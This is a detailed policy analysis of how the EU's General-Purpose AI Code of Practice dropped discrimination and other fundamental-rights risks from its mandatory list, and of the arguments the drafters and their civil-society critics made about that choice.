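# The dispute over fundamental-rights risks in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

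## The EU rules for the largest AI models and the role of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it in July 2025 after a dispute over which risks it should require those companies to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, listed four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination from the mandatory list to an optional one, which also included risks to privacy and democratic processes. Many civil society groups protested, as did lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act, the law the Code helps companies follow. The final Code rearranged the lists but did not add risks to fundamental rights to the mandatory four.

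### Models and systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament). Under the legal definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently do many different tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of applications. An AI system, which is a broader category and closer to the user, is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

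In practice, the system is usually the product and the model is a component of it. Suppose one firm trains a large language model, and a software company uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The first firm is a model provider, the software company is a downstream provider, and its tool is a system. One company can hold both roles, for example when it runs a chatbot on a model it trained.

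The rules for models generally apply even when a developer offers a model only as part of its own product. Under recital 97 of the Act, a model generally counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The exception covers only models that are used purely internally, are not essential to any product or service for others, and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, the category that carries the heaviest duties, do not qualify for it.

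A biased ranking of applicants could originate in the model, in the tool that uses it, or in both, and different companies answer for each. The Code's rules on risk apply only to the provider of the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the part of the final Code at issue in the dispute, states that it is not relevant for providers of AI systems as such. It adds that a model provider should still consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee them, the system around the model and the other software the model may be built into.

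### Which models carry the extra duties

Regulators use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a rough sign of what the model can do. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, under guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

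The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the basic duties of every provider of such a model. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as a "model with systemic risk". The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations (FLOP), a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission may also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds "capabilities or an impact equivalent"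 to those of such models, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

The presumption therefore depends on how much computation a developer used, regardless of how many people use the model. The word "impact" gives the Commission more discretion when it designates a model. The Commission can also change the threshold by secondary legislation. It is still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026, though the Commission describes it as under review.

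### What Article 55 requires

Four further duties apply to these models. According to the text on the artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", along with their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
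- track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The dispute concerns the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act contains no closed list of the risks this duty covers, so the duty's scope depends on the meaning of "systemic risk". A provider must assess and mitigate any harm within that meaning, even if the Code does not mention it, but Article 55 gives the Commission no basis to demand an assessment of other harms.

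The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) explicitly mentions fundamental rights. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and any breach of EU-law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". Those rights are set out in the EU's Charter and include non-discrimination, privacy, data protection and freedom of expression.

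### The definition of systemic risk

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk builds on the term "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative and rises as the most advanced models improve, so an ability that put a model at the frontier in one year may be ordinary two years later.

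Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' "reach", or from harm that they do, or can reasonably be expected to do, to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. The risk must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to the people who use the result. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

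The text includes fundamental rights, but it also includes the words "specific to", and lawyers disagree over whether those words exclude harms that weaker models also cause. The Act has many such ambiguities. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, general editor of this scholarly guide to the provisions, says that many of the most consequential ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

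Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk. A recital is a paragraph in the preamble to an EU law that helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duty by itself. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" negative effects connected with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and public health and safety. The list also includes negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

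A longer list comes next, of matters to which "international approaches" have so far drawn attention:

- intentional misuse, and failures of control where a model departs from human intent;
- CBRN risks, for instance where a model makes weapons easier to design or acquire;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- the effects of interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
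- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or whole societies;
- disinformation and harm to privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction across a city, a field of activity or a community.

According to the same recital, such risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach", and the conditions that influence them include misuse, reliability, fairness and security, as well as the model's autonomy, its access to tools and the way its developer releases it. Both sides of the dispute draw on this recital. Samwald and colleagues cite it, together with Article 55(1), as the legal basis for the Code's commitment on identifying systemic risks.

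### The Code and its authors

Article 55 contains no test protocols, thresholds or procedure for deciding when a risk is acceptable. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply that detail. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. The provisions to which a code contributes include those on a taxonomy of systemic risks, so a list of risks was part of the Code's task from the beginning. The AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, must ensure that a code covers at least the obligations of model providers, including those for systemic risk. The AI Office may invite companies to adhere to a code but cannot compel them to.

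The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024 and set up four working groups to draft the Code, rather than having officials write it. It picked the groups' chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. Participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission's account.

The title page of the final safety chapter lists nine of these experts. The chairs are Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner; and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. The vice-chairs are Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

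A far larger group commented. Marcelin and Apraxine cite a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 participants in the first round, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gives a figure of around 1,000 stakeholders in the working groups and provider workshops. Model providers had their own workshops alongside the general meetings, and one of these workshops contributed to the first draft. By March 2025 the chairs were also planning extra workshops for civil society and for downstream industry.

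The first draft came out in November 2024, and the working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The second draft followed on 19 December. The third, which cut the mandatory list back to the four risks, appeared on 11 March 2025, and participants had until 30 March to send written comments. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May for the code, but the final version came out on 10 July.

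That version has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

### What a signature is worth

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a formal European technical standard that standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A company that complies with one gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities start from the assumption that it meets the obligations the standard covers. Article 55(2) attaches no presumption to a code, although some descriptions of the Code credit signatories with a "presumption of compliance". Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter's objectives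 that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Marcelin and Apraxine expected harmonised standards to follow only in a few years.

Signing the Code still has considerable practical value. On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment of the Code, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the Code "an adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. It also says that, at first, the AI Office will treat signatories that have not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. Companies can withdraw at any time. They can also sign only some chapters, but they then lose the benefit for the chapters they leave out.

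A company that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission expects it to explain how its own measures achieve this, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, which helps explain why people fought so hard over a voluntary document. The AI Office can routinely check risks on the Code's mandatory list. To pursue a signatory over any other risk, it would probably have to argue from the Act's own definition of systemic risk.

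The Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Commission may also give the Code general validity in the EU by approving it through an implementing act, unless a committee of member-state experts rejects the plan by qualified majority.

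The duties apply whether or not a provider signs the Code. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers, such as demands for information, access to models and recalls, until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

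## Which risks the third draft made optional, and what that changed

Each of the Code's three public drafts divided risks into those that every signatory had to assess and others that a signatory could add. None of the drafts took effect, but their exact wording matters because the protests of spring 2025 were about a change from one draft to the next.

### How the lists changed

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. It added that signatories "may identify" others, such as major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance, and large-scale harm to public health, democratic processes, fundamental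 rights or the environment.

The division into mandatory and optional risks dates from the first draft. The second draft made it easier to see by giving the optional risks their own numbered section. In November 2024 the drafters were still unsure where the line should fall. They asked participants what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks to add to the main list first, and how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

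The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, had five mandatory risks. The drafters had folded automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", their new name for loss of control. Discrimination stayed on the list, and its description grew from one line to a paragraph that now covered model propensities (tendencies, as opposed to abilities) that cause illegal discrimination on a large scale. In a box added to this draft, the AI Office warned that the lists might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, because all providers have to interpret "systemic risk" the same way, whether or not they sign the Code.

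The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the mandatory list to four risks. The drafters wrote that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws were better suited to addressing some of the other risks. Discrimination moved to Appendix 1.2, where the third draft lists the optional risks.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) |
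|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Mandatory, within loss of human oversight | Mandatory, within loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory, with persuasion and disinformation | Mandatory | Mandatory |
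| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |
| Privacy | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| CSAM and NCII | Open question | Optional | Optional |
| Democratic processes | Optional, but election interference mandatory under manipulation | Optional, but election interference mandatory under manipulation | Optional |
| Major accidents, critical infrastructure | Optional | Optional | Optional |
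| Environment | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Discrimination is the only whole item that the third draft moved from the mandatory list to the optional one. The third draft also left privacy, CSAM and NCII off the mandatory list, but they had never been on it.

The change to democratic processes is easier to miss because it happened within the item on manipulation. In the first draft, that item included disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media. In the second, it covered large-scale manipulation "with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values", with election interference again as an example. The third draft dropped this language and defined the risk by its effect on individuals. The model had to enable someone to distort people's behaviour, leading them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made and causing significant harm on a large scale.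 Its examples were the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, large-scale fraud, and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity. A campaign to swing an election could still meet this definition, but providers would have to reach that conclusion themselves.

### What Appendix 1.2 contained

The drafters gave the appendix a cautious title, "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". It had three entries, each with examples:

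- risks to public health, safety or public security, such as risks to critical sectors, risks to critical infrastructure and the risk of major accidents;
- risks to fundamental rights, such as risks to freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data, and risks from CSAM and NCII;
- risks to society as a whole, such as risks to the environment, non-human welfare, the stability of the financial system and democratic processes, and risks from illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content.

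According to a note under the list, the drafters based it on the Act's definition of systemic risk. The three entries follow the areas of harm named in that definition almost word for word. The drafters thus put the harms from the definition in the optional appendix, but chose the four mandatory risks by the definition's other requirement, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Since the appendix gives only examples, a harm it does not name could still qualify. The third draft dropped some of the second draft's examples, including surveillance, harm to human agency, and the danger that many systems fail together because they rely on the same few models. It named freedom of expression and financial stability for the first time, although the earlier drafts had covered them under broader headings.

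### How a signatory would choose among the optional risks

The risks in Appendix 1.2 of the third draft were optional only in a loose sense. Under Measure II.3.1, signatories had to select four other listed risks for assessment and apply a two-condition test to any remaining risks, including those in Appendix 1.2.

The first condition was that a signatory could reasonably foresee its model posing other systemic risks. To decide this, it would consider "as appropriate" Appendix 1.2, the nature of the risk, and its possible sources. Other relevant evidence included the behaviour of similar models on the market, current research, and the views of experts and of groups likely to be affected.

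Under the second condition, a foreseeable risk counted only if it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. A signatory had to select any risk that met both conditions (the draft's word was "shall"). If a provider concluded that its model posed a privacy risk of this kind, the draft would not have allowed it to ignore that risk.

In this respect the third draft was stricter than the second. Under the second draft, signatories committed to considering the additional risks, but a later passage only "invited" them to draw on that list when they identified risks. The draft had no rule for when they had to include one. The drafters offered ten considerations as a guide, and one was whether the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. Others included the model's reach, the speed and irreversibility of the harm, and whether the model provider was in a position to assess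 the risk.

The third draft turned specificity from one consideration among ten into a condition. Reach disappeared from the considerations, of which the drafters kept six, in Appendix 1.3:

- the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models;
- the harm can have large-scale effects;
- it can materialise rapidly;
- it can compound or cascade through several layers of systems or society;
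- it is very difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a small group of actors or a small number of events can cause significant harm.

The rule was therefore firmer, but the gate was narrower. For harms that mostly come from wide use, such as discrimination, the outcome depended on the meaning of "specific to". The draft left the provider to make that judgement first. (The final Code rewrote this step, and signatories now compile a list of possible risks from broad types, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).)

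### A CV-screening model under the second draft

The earlier example of a tool that ranks job applicants shows what the change meant in practice. Suppose many employers screen CVs with software from different makers, all built on the same frontier model. The model gives lower scores to applicants who write in a minority dialect. Nobody intended this, and no single employer sees enough applications to notice the pattern.

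The second draft's item on discrimination fits this case closely. Its examples included the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the use of a model to build other applications, which can spread a discriminatory pattern to many systems at once. The item excluded deliberate misuse, so it would have covered an unintended bias but not an employer who instructed the model to reject certain applicants. It also covered only illegal discrimination. If most speakers of the dialect belong to one ethnic minority, the scores would probably count as indirect discrimination unless the employer could justify them. Indirect discrimination is a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

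The model's provider could not have left the risk out. It would have had to:

1. include large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks it identified;
2. analyse how the model could lead to it, and estimate the level of risk;
3. define risk tiers in its safety framework, with at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, and describe the measures that would keep the model below it;
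4. collect evidence, for instance by giving the model pairs of CVs that differ only in dialect and comparing the scores;
5. report the results to the AI Office, with the risk both before and after its safety measures;
6. assess the risk again at least every six months while the model was in use.

This would not have guaranteed a fair model, because each provider would have set its own tiers and the draft set no maximum gap between the scores. The drafters asked for tiers on a comparable scale across companies only "where possible". A provider could have set a generous limit and kept within it, but it would have had to look for the problem and commit in writing to a limit that the AI Office could then question.

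### The same model under the third draft

Under the third draft, the provider starts with the two conditions. Foreseeability is easy to establish because recruitment is a well-known use of language models, and the draft pointed signatories to research and to the groups likely to be affected.

Specificity is much harder to show. The provider could argue that weaker models also mark down non-standard language, as older screening software might, and that the problem therefore does not come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. On that view, the analysis ends there, and the provider has no duty under the Code to test the CVs, set a limit or fix the model.

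The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, however, argues in its brief *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025) that such bias can increase as models get larger. It cites research which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English even as they understand it better. If the same held for the dialect in the CVs, the link to capability would be much stronger. But the finding concerns an American dialect, and a provider could dispute whether it applies to its own model or to hiring in Europe.

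The considerations in Appendix 1.3 do not settle the matter either. The harm is large in scale, since a fault in one model can pass through recruitment software to employers and affect many people. But it builds up gradually, and the provider can retrain the model, though that does not help applicants who have already missed out on a job.

The provider still had to record in its Model Report, the file on each model's risks and safeguards, which risks it had selected. It also had to give the AI Office an unredacted copy by the time the model went on the market. An official who read the report could see that discrimination was missing and ask why. But the AI Office could not have used the list to insist on an assessment, as it could have under the second draft.

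Other provisions might have exposed the bias. The third draft kept "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk, so a provider had to consider it when studying the listed risks. That would not have helped here, because ranking CVs unfairly is not manipulation or loss of control. Where necessary, signatories also had to carry out exploratory testing with experts or lay people from civil society, one of whom might have thought to try a dialect. If the bias led to a breach of equality law, the provider might have had to report it as a serious incident, but only after it had harmed applicants.

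### Risk tiers

If the provider instead decides that the bias is specific to high-impact capabilities and selects it, it must write at least one scenario of how the harm could occur, analyse the risk, and compare the result with criteria for an acceptable level of risk. Measure II.1.2 required such criteria for every risk a signatory identified.

The third draft required risk tiers only for the four listed risks and made them optional for others, after participants commented that tiers might not always be appropriate. The required tiers had to be measurable, and for each listed risk at least one had to mark a level that the company considered unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. For cyber offence, the drafters gave the example of a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state cyber organisation, at or below the cost of human experts. Signatories also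 had to use their best efforts to track the listed risks with quantitative indicators, but had more freedom in how they measured the others.

For the CV model, a tier might have been a maximum difference in scores between matched applications. A provider that selected the risk could have set such a limit or described in general terms how it would judge the results.

CDT calls the tiers "red lines" and considers them one of the main benefits of putting a risk on the mandatory list. It also credits the third draft with newly requiring companies to describe how they would decide not to release or use a model when their safeguards were insufficient. CDT says these protections would not apply to fundamental rights as long as those risks stayed in Appendix 1.2. This is correct for risks that a provider never selects, but it goes further than the text for risks that the provider does select, because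 the rule on acceptance criteria covers every identified risk and the rule on decisions not to proceed is not limited to the four on the mandatory list.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the third draft of the Code, shows how easily a company could have covered only four risks. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer that wants to address catastrophic risks. It sets thresholds and scenarios for cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but none for discrimination or privacy. Its CBRN threshold, for example, is reached when a model's guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. METR notes that nobody has reviewed the framework for legal compliance. The framework is weak evidence of what real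 companies would have done, but a company short of time would have adapted this kind of template, and would have had to add fundamental rights on its own initiative.

### Outside assessors and the companies that build on the model

The third draft strengthened the requirement for independent outside assessment, including a first assessment before a model reached the market. CDT welcomed this but noted that Measure II.11.1 required assessors to examine only the risks the provider had identified, not any it had wrongly left out. In the CV example, if the provider had dismissed the bias at the selection stage, the assessors would have had to check the model for cyber and weapons risks but not for that bias.

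This is probably the most serious practical effect, because it weakens the check on the provider's judgement where the provider has most reason to choose narrowly. Civil society organisations made the same complaint in a March 2025 joint letter published by CDT (2025).

The letter also predicts that downstream providers would receive less information, since a model provider could argue that it need not share anything about optional risks it had not selected. The recruitment software company in the example did not train the model and may not know how it treats the dialect. CDT notes that model providers had to document how they detected bias in the training data but did not have to pass this information on. A general clause did require them to share what downstream providers need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations well. A known bias against certain applicants would seem to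 be such a limitation, but CDT doubts that model providers would share it without a more specific obligation. It concludes that the draft would leave the whole burden of finding and reducing these risks to the companies downstream.

That conclusion is too strong for a provider that knows about the bias, because of the general clause. It is more convincing for a provider that has never tested for the bias, because that provider has nothing to share.

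Two further changes in the third draft applied to every risk but mattered more for the optional ones. The second draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions where necessary, while the third required this only where publication was necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. That would have made it harder for journalists, researchers and equality bodies to see whether a company had considered discrimination at all. The drafters also removed a measure under which providers would have documented how many businesses and individuals used a model, reasoning that the Act did not require it and that companies with proprietary models probably kept such figures anyway. The number of users may matter little for a weapons risk, since one malicious user can be enough, but it is one of the main facts needed to estimate how many applicants the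 CV model's bias affects.

The civil society letter also argues that a Code which mentions fundamental rights only for information is a poor model for the harmonised standards that will eventually replace it, because it does not tell standard writers where an investigation should start. The third draft described the Code as a possible bridge to such standards, so a short mandatory list could have influenced the rules even after the Code was replaced.

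## The drafters' case for a short mandatory list

The drafters shortened the list even though they did not consider discrimination a minor problem. In their notes to the European Commission's third draft, they stressed that some of the risks they had left off were serious, and gave reasons for dealing with them elsewhere. They gave more reasons in an online explainer about the safety section, and again when the final Code came out in July 2025. Other parts of their case are known only from critics. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from civil society organisations in March 2025, quotes the explainer and describes further arguments without naming who made them.

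Put together, the case has five premises:

1. The AI Act covers only risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. Weaker models also cause discrimination and privacy harms.
3. Those harms arise mostly where a company uses a model in a product.
4. Other EU laws deal with them better.
5. A short list close to companies' existing safety frameworks makes compliance feasible and signing likely.

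If the Act covers only risks specific to frontier models, and discrimination is not one of them, the drafters had little choice but to leave it off the mandatory list, because Article 55 gives no basis for requiring providers to assess any other risk. The arguments about products, other laws and feasibility are policy reasons why a Code might leave out a risk even if it could count as systemic.

### The limits of the definition

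The drafters published their fullest statement on the Act's definition of systemic risk four months after the third draft. All nine chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter signed it, and it appears on *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website that vice-chair Alexander Zacherl runs. They wrote that the "core component" of the definition is that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. They had therefore drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so.

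They also asked the Commission to say, in its enforcement priorities, that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". This suggests that the Commission had not yet clearly committed to their reading.

The third draft relied on the same assumption about numbers, which helps explain its short list. The Act places extra duties on a few companies because of what their models can do, so it makes sense for those duties to cover the dangers that distinguish those models. If hundreds of smaller models can cause a harm just as easily, extra duties for a dozen companies would leave most of it unaddressed.

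This premise holds only if the words "specific to" limit the definition. The later reference to fundamental rights would then only describe whom a frontier risk might hurt, without bringing in other risks. CDT reads the definition differently and points out that recital 110 names bias and privacy.

The definition excludes discrimination and privacy harms only if weaker models also cause them, which the drafters did not spell out in their notes. Their classification of the sources of risk gives this idea some support, because they listed hacking, weapons knowledge and manipulation as capabilities, but "discriminatory bias" as a propensity. A fairly weak model can be strongly biased, whereas only a very capable one could plan and carry out a sophisticated attack on a power grid.

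That weaker models also cause some discrimination does not justify leaving it off the mandatory list, though. Fraudsters can use weaker models too, yet the drafters kept large-scale fraud on the list as an example of harmful manipulation. They therefore need a reading of "specific to" that includes fraud but excludes bias. That could work if advanced models make fraud much worse but leave discrimination roughly unchanged, which CDT's evidence on dialect prejudice calls into question.

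### Product makers and other laws

Only the critics report the argument about products in full. According to the joint letter, the explanation was that risks to fundamental rights and children's rights arise more clearly in AI systems than in models, so the companies that build the systems should deal with them. The drafters came close to making this argument in their notes, where they referred some of the risks to the Act's chapters on AI systems.

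The CV-screening example shows why the argument is appealing. The model's provider does not know which jobs the employers are filling, what score an applicant needs, or whether a person checks the ranking. The recruitment software company knows much more and can test its tool on realistic applications. The same model might do no harm if another company used it to summarise meetings. By contrast, a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any product that lets users ask it questions.

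This premise holds only if the companies that build products can find and correct the faults. A software company that discovers a bias against a dialect can adjust its own tool or switch to another model, but it usually cannot retrain the model. Other companies building on the same model would each have to discover the bias themselves. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that signed the joint letter, compares models to car engines, which regulators hold to a common standard instead of certifying each vehicle separately.

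The argument from other laws is the drafters' own. They wrote that some of the risks they had considered for the mandatory list "were found to be better addressed" elsewhere, and they named four places:

- the AI Act's own rules for AI systems;
- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR);
- the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries;
- the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms.

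Their note did not say which law was meant to deal with which risk. The rules for AI systems were probably meant to cover discrimination in areas such as hiring, the GDPR to cover privacy, and the Digital Services Act to cover illegal content, including CSAM and NCII. The role of the Digital Markets Act is less clear, because it is mainly about competition.

The harms are "better addressed" by these laws only if the laws apply to a company that can prevent the harms, and apply early enough for it to do so; mentioning the same harms is not enough. Article 55 would also have to allow the Code to divide responsibility in this way. The civil society organisations argue that it does not, because the Act requires model providers to assess every systemic risk, even where other companies have duties for the same risk.

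The drafters also did not apply this reasoning to every risk. The third draft's guide to recognising harmful manipulation refers to techniques covered by the Commission's guidelines on practices that the AI Act already prohibits, yet manipulation stayed on the mandatory list. The existence of another rule therefore cannot have been enough to remove a risk. The case for leaving discrimination off the list also depends on the claim that it is not specific to the most advanced models.

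### Feasibility and a list that could grow

In their notes on selecting risks, the drafters wrote that they wanted to guide signatories while keeping the process "practical and feasible". One of their drafting principles was that the Code should not impose a burden excessive for its purpose.

Each mandatory risk added considerable work. A signatory had to set risk tiers and estimate when its models would reach the capabilities that some of those tiers described. Any test results it reported to the AI Office had to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading scientific journal. Adding discrimination, privacy, CSAM and election interference as separate items would have at least doubled the number of mandatory risks.

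The drafters also tried to save companies work elsewhere. They dropped the second draft's fixed six-month cycle for repeating assessments and allowed simple tests where these could rule out a risk, so that companies could focus on "what really counts".

The drafters did not intend the four risks to be a final list. They explained that the chapter's methods could also handle risks that providers might add later, and that they wanted to avoid locking in "an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" at a time of great uncertainty. They recommended a full review of the Code every two years. Under the preamble in the European Commission's third draft, providers' legal duty also extends beyond the Code's measures.

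The drafters' best answer to the charge that they had abandoned fundamental rights is probably that the list was a minimum for the first version and did not narrow the legal duty under the Act. But this would protect people in practice only if companies added risks they had not been specifically told to add, or if the AI Office pressed them to do so.

### Existing company frameworks

The explainer also made a practical argument. As the joint letter quotes it, the aim was to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". The critics present these phrases as a defence of shortening the list of risks, but the phrases do not mention the list.

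A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The letter's footnotes list nine that the explainer cited, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. Building on these frameworks helps because the companies already have staff and tests for many of the risks, and the AI Office can ask them to keep promises they have made in public. METR (2025) later showed that the Code and company policies fit together well, in an updated example framework that draws mainly on the final Code's safety chapter and secondarily on common elements of those policies.

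Critics also worried that the list was being kept short to win signatures. The organisations behind the joint letter wrote that the chairs seemed to be under "huge pressure" to minimise the Code so that as many companies as possible would sign.

There is a reasonable argument for giving way to some of that pressure. Companies sign the Code chapter by chapter, so a provider that could not accept the item on discrimination would have had to reject the whole safety chapter, including its commitments on weapons and cyber-attacks. This justifies a shorter list only if a longer one would have driven companies away, and if losing them would have been worse than losing the extra assessments. Both are hard to show, because Meta refused to sign a Code with only four mandatory risks, and companies that do not sign still have to comply with the Act.

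The civil society organisations object mainly to what the frameworks leave out. They say that only one of the frameworks cited in the explainer aims to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material, but do not name it. They add that many, including Meta's and Google's, omit bias and discrimination. They conclude that existing frameworks are not adequate for complying with the Act, and that any compromise must still implement the Act faithfully.

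The objection is right that company frameworks, though good evidence of what developers can manage, are not evidence of what the law requires. Developers wrote them voluntarily and mostly with catastrophic risks in mind, so they naturally resemble a list of catastrophic risks. If the Act does cover discrimination, the lack of company testing for it is a reason to require the tests. The organisations also dispute that such tests would be impractical, and cite a hazard taxonomy for general-purpose models from MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

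The frameworks do support the narrower claim that, if two versions of the Code would both satisfy the Act, it is sensible to choose the one companies can put into practice sooner. But ease of compliance cannot show that the shorter version satisfies the Act, so the argument still depends on what the definition means.

### Outside supporters

Some people outside the drafting team welcomed the mandatory list because it asked for more than companies were already doing. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risks and rates companies' safety frameworks. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the final version, Campos (2025) complained that companies had been "cherry picking" which risks to cover, with only some including persuasion and only some including cyber-attacks. As far as he knew, no laboratory except perhaps Google DeepMind covered all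 the usual risks.

A common list ends this cherry picking. Campos expected it to raise standards at the weakest companies and push the best ones further. He praised other demands in the Code that go beyond normal practice, such as writing out concrete scenarios of harm and estimating how likely they are. These demands also weaken the accusation that the drafters copied what companies had already written. His argument supports a mandatory list that applies to everyone, but it doesn't justify keeping discrimination off that list, since a longer common list would prevent cherry picking just as well.

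Support for the safety chapter as a whole is easier to find than support for leaving fundamental rights off the mandatory list. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, presents the final Code as a powerful incentive for frontier developers to adopt measurably safer practices. Someone who holds this view could still prefer a longer list.

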